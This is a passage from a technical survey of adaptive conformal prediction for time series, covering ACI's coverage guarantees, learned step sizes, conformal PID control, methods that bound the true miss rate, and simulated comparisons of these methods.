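With $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.005$, the bound is 18 percentage points after 1,000 steps and 1.8 points after 10,000. Most of that allowance is for intervals that are too wide. Fang points out that if $\alpha_1 = \alpha$, the share of misses can exceed the target by at most $(\alpha+\gamma)/(\gamma T)$, which is 0.2 points after 10,000 steps. The number of misses therefore never exceeds a tenth of the steps so far by more than 21.

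The proof uses no probabilities. It holds for every sequence of values, even one chosen by an opponent who knows the method, and for any forecaster, including one that changes at every step. It doesn't use ranks, so it doesn't need exchangeability, which the rank proof relied on to make every rank equally likely.

The forecaster needs to learn the outcomes, and a forecast made at noon for 16:00 can't be scored as a hit or miss until four hours later. By the time the working level reaches zero, the forecaster may already have issued three more forecasts that will miss. With a delay of $h$ steps, the limit on excess misses rises from $\alpha/\gamma + 1$ to $\alpha/\gamma + h$, which is 24 instead of 21 for forecasts four hours ahead.

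### What the guarantee leaves open

With a 10% target error rate, a forecaster could issue the whole number line for nine hours and the empty set for the tenth, then repeat. The number of misses would always be within one of the target, closer than ACI's bound requires, but the intervals would be worthless. The probability of a miss at each step would also be 0% or 100%, so the long-run guarantee doesn't imply the right probability at each step. The reverse implication fails too, although Barber and Tibshirani call the long-run guarantee the weaker one. A forecaster could instead roll a ten-sided die once, then issue the empty set at every step if it lands on one and the whole number line at every step otherwise. The probability of a miss would be 10% at every step, but the share of misses in any run would be either 0% or 100%.

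ACI's realized coverage is therefore a poor measure of how well it is working, because the update forces average coverage to the target even when individual intervals are too wide or too narrow. Suppose the scores are independent and the forecaster knows their distribution exactly, so that the probability of a miss at step $t$ equals $\alpha_t$. Then $\alpha_t$ fluctuates around 0.1 with a standard deviation of about 1.5 percentage points for $\gamma = 0.005$ and about 4.7 points for $\gamma = 0.05$. With the smaller step, realized coverage over a year of hourly forecasts typically differs from 90% by only 0.03 points, a tenth of what independent misses would give.

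Coverage over shorter stretches is more informative, and Gibbs and Candès plotted it over 500 trading days at a time. They tested 12 stocks and showed the four on which a fixed error level failed most clearly, including Fannie Mae in the 2008 financial crisis. ACI's local coverage stayed within the range that independent trials would produce. That result depended on dividing each error by the predicted volatility to compute the score. Without this division, local coverage swung much more widely around 90%.

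Gibbs and Candès also prove a result about single steps, under extra assumptions. The distribution of the data depends on a hidden state that follows a Markov chain. The forecaster and the calibration scores stay fixed, and the process has run long enough to settle down. In each state there is an ideal working level $\alpha^*_t$ that would give a miss probability of exactly $\alpha$. If the miss probability changes by at most $L$ times any change in the working level, then the average squared distance between the actual miss probability and $\alpha$ is at most

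$$\frac{L(1+\gamma)}{\gamma}\, E\,|\alpha^*_{t+1} - \alpha^*_t| + \frac{L\gamma}{2}.$$

A larger step shrinks the drift term but increases the noise term. The best step size $\gamma$ is the square root of twice the average drift. A step of 0.005 is therefore best if the ideal level moves by an average of 0.0000125 per hour, or 0.11 over a year. Even then, with $L = 1$, the bound allows a typical distance of 7 percentage points from the ideal level. With the same step and no drift, it allows 5 points, compared with the 1.5 points calculated above.

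### Learning the step size

Nobody knows the speed of the drift in advance, so several methods learn the step size from the data. AgACI, from *Adaptive Conformal Predictions for Time Series*, runs copies of ACI with different step sizes and averages their working error levels, giving more weight to the copies that have performed best since the start. It scores each copy by the pinball loss between its level and the highest error level at which the interval would still have contained the observed value.

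Gibbs and Candès (2022) argue in *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* that a long history makes AgACI slow to adapt when conditions change. Their version, DtACI, uses the same idea but discounts old losses. They compared the two on simulated data whose mean moved between −0.075 and 0.075, then between −1.5 and 1.5, and then in the narrow range again. AgACI was slow to increase its step size in the middle phase and never reduced it in the last one, where its coverage errors were large. When conditions did not change, AgACI was slightly better than DtACI.

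DtACI does not keep ACI's exact long-run guarantee unless its discounting fades over time, which would also make it slower to adapt. Gibbs and Candès found the resulting bias too small to matter in their examples. They also respond to Bastani and colleagues' criticism that ACI may reach 90% coverage only because intervals that are too wide make up for others that are too narrow. DtACI's bounds apply to every stretch of a given length, so they limit this effect between distant periods if the ideal level changes slowly and the scores have a smooth distribution.

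### Adjusting the width instead of the error level

Angelopoulos, Candès and Tibshirani (2023), in *Conformal PID Control for Time Series Prediction*, apply the update to the threshold itself:

$$q_{t+1} = q_t + \eta\,(\text{err}_t - \alpha).$$

This quantile tracker needs no list of calibration scores. The suggested step $\eta$ is about a tenth of the highest recent score, which is 1.2 in the worked example. A threshold of 9 then becomes 9.96 after a miss and 8.76 after a hit. The long-run guarantee is the same as before as long as the scores are bounded, and the user need not know the bound. A run of misses never produces an infinite interval, but the threshold can take a long time to catch up when scores jump. If every score jumped to 100 while the threshold was 9 and the step stayed at 1.2, the tracker would miss 95 times in a row.

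Conformal PID control, named after a standard type of feedback controller, adds two terms to the tracker. One grows with the running total of excess misses and extends the long-run guarantee to unbounded scores. The other is a second model's forecast of the next score's quantile. In four-week-ahead forecasts of COVID-19 deaths in California, the official ensemble's 80% intervals missed eight times in ten weeks during the winter wave of 2020–21. PID control cut that to three, because the second model could learn from errors in other states. It also produced much narrower intervals than ACI for electricity demand in New South Wales, where the forecasting model was retrained only once a day and its errors followed a daily pattern. A better forecasting model would have left less of a pattern for the second model to predict.

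Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024) show in *Online conformal prediction with decaying step sizes* that, with a constant step size, the tracker will issue intervals with 0% coverage infinitely often and intervals with 100% coverage infinitely often. This holds even if the data are independent draws from one distribution and the model never changes, because a long enough run of hits or misses eventually pushes the threshold to an extreme. With a small step, such runs may be too rare for anyone to see one.

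The step size can instead shrink over time, for example in proportion to $t^{-0.6}$. If the data are stable and the scores have a continuous distribution, the coverage of each single interval then converges to $1-\alpha$. The long-run guarantee still holds, but it is looser. If the step size starts at a tenth of the largest possible score, the bound on the gap between average coverage and $1-\alpha$ after 10,000 observations is 0.1 percentage points with a constant step size and 28 points with one that shrinks like $t^{-0.6}$. Small steps also make the tracker slow to respond to a late change, so the user may increase the step size again after a suspected break, as long as such resets are rare.

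### Controlling the true miss rate

Fang (November 2026) studies the true miss rate, the probability of a miss given everything known when the forecaster issues the interval. Ideally, this rate would stay below $\alpha$ at every step, with high probability. Fang proves that no method with finite intervals can ensure this if the distribution may shift arbitrarily, because, as Barber and colleagues argued for a break at the next step, the data so far look the same whether or not a break is coming. However wide the finite intervals are, the next value can shift so far that, with probability at least 99%, the true miss rate is 99% or more.

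One bad interval has little effect on a long average, so Fang controls averages of the true miss rate instead. Given the past, the difference between the true miss rate and the realized miss (1 or 0) has mean zero, however the data drift. Betting on these differences is therefore a fair game, as in the test of exchangeability, and inequalities like Ville's yield a confidence sequence, a margin that holds at all times at once with, say, 95% probability. The average true miss rate is at most the realized share of misses plus this margin.

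Fang's method for the running average since the start is a version of ACI that counts misses more cautiously. It adds the margin to the misses so far and sets aside a fixed reserve for misses that occur before the method can react. With 95% probability, the running average stays below $\alpha$ at every moment, under any shift. The drawback is that the intervals at the start cover the whole number line. For a 5% error level and the tightest margin Fang tried, this period lasts at least 310 steps.

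Fang simulated 500 runs of 10,000 steps, with changes after steps 4,000 and 7,000 and a target miss rate of 5%. The table gives the highest running average of the true miss rate in the median run, the share of infinite intervals, and the median width of the finite ones.

| Method | Highest average miss rate | Infinite, steps 1–4,000 | Width, steps 1–4,000 | Width, after step 7,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
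| Split conformal, moving window | 7.9% | 0% | 3.93 | 13.16 |
| ACI | 5.9% | 0% | 3.94 | 14.75 |
| Fang's running-average method | 3.9% | 16% | 4.21 | 15.07 |

The running average of Fang's method stayed below 5% in every run. ACI's running average exceeded 5% at some point in almost every run, but it also did so in a simulation without any shift, because the maximum over 10,000 steps reflects only the worst moment.

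For users who may care more about recent reliability, Fang's second method controls a rolling average, such as the average over the latest half of the run. It issued infinite intervals for 46% of the first 4,000 steps, and its finite intervals were about a quarter wider than ACI's. For a fixed window of 500 steps, the guarantee is useless in practice because 96% of the intervals were infinite. The window allows only 25 misses, while the margin keeps growing with the length of the run. Plain ACI has no such guarantee, yet its true miss rate over 500 steps peaked at 7.5% in the median run, compared with 27.9% for the split method.

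### A comparison on simulated series

*A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Time Series Forecasting* (November 2025) compares ACI with other methods on four simulated processes. Three are stationary: a first-order autoregression with coefficient 0.8, a similar series with a moving-average term, and one with changing volatility. In the fourth, the mean rises by one standard deviation of the noise at the start of the test period. Each series has 900 points, split equally between training, calibration and testing. All methods use a linear autoregression that stays fixed after training, though EnbPI averages 25 versions of it. The target coverage is 90%, and results are averaged over 50 runs.

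| Method | Coverage, stationary series | Coverage after the mean shift | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split conformal | near 90% | about 84% | lowest |
| Equal weights on the last 50 calibration scores | near 90% | 81% | about the same |
| Exponential or linear weights | near 90% | near 90% | about the same |
| ACI, steps of 0.001 to 0.01 | near 90% | near 90% | moderately higher |
| EnbPI | near 90% | near 90% | much higher |

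On the stationary series, EnbPI had the widest intervals. Split conformal prediction, the weighted versions and ACI had similar, narrower ones, so the more complex methods had no advantage there. The paper recommends split conformal prediction for stable series, and weights or ACI where shifts are likely. It did not test AgACI or PID control.

The results for the mean shift are hard to reconcile with the design. All 300 calibration scores come from before the shift, so giving more weight to the later ones should not widen the intervals on average, yet two of the three weighting schemes reportedly restored coverage. ACI with a step of 0.001 has a similar problem. If 16% of the 300 test intervals missed, that would be 18 misses above the target, and the working level would fall by only 0.018, too little to raise coverage from 84% to about 90%. The experiment probably differed from its description,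 so its ranking of methods after a shift is weak evidence.

With a fixed forecaster, only the intervals adjust. Chrétien and colleagues compared a quantile tracker with the weighted quantile, using the linear regression that forgets old data for both. Under gradual drift, the tracker did nearly as well, with 89.2% coverage, while storing one number instead of all past scores. After sudden changes it covered 87.6%, about 3 points less than the weighted quantile. On the daily bicycle rentals it covered only 77.3%, about 9 points less, because the series had fewer than 600 steps, too few for the tracker to follow the trend.
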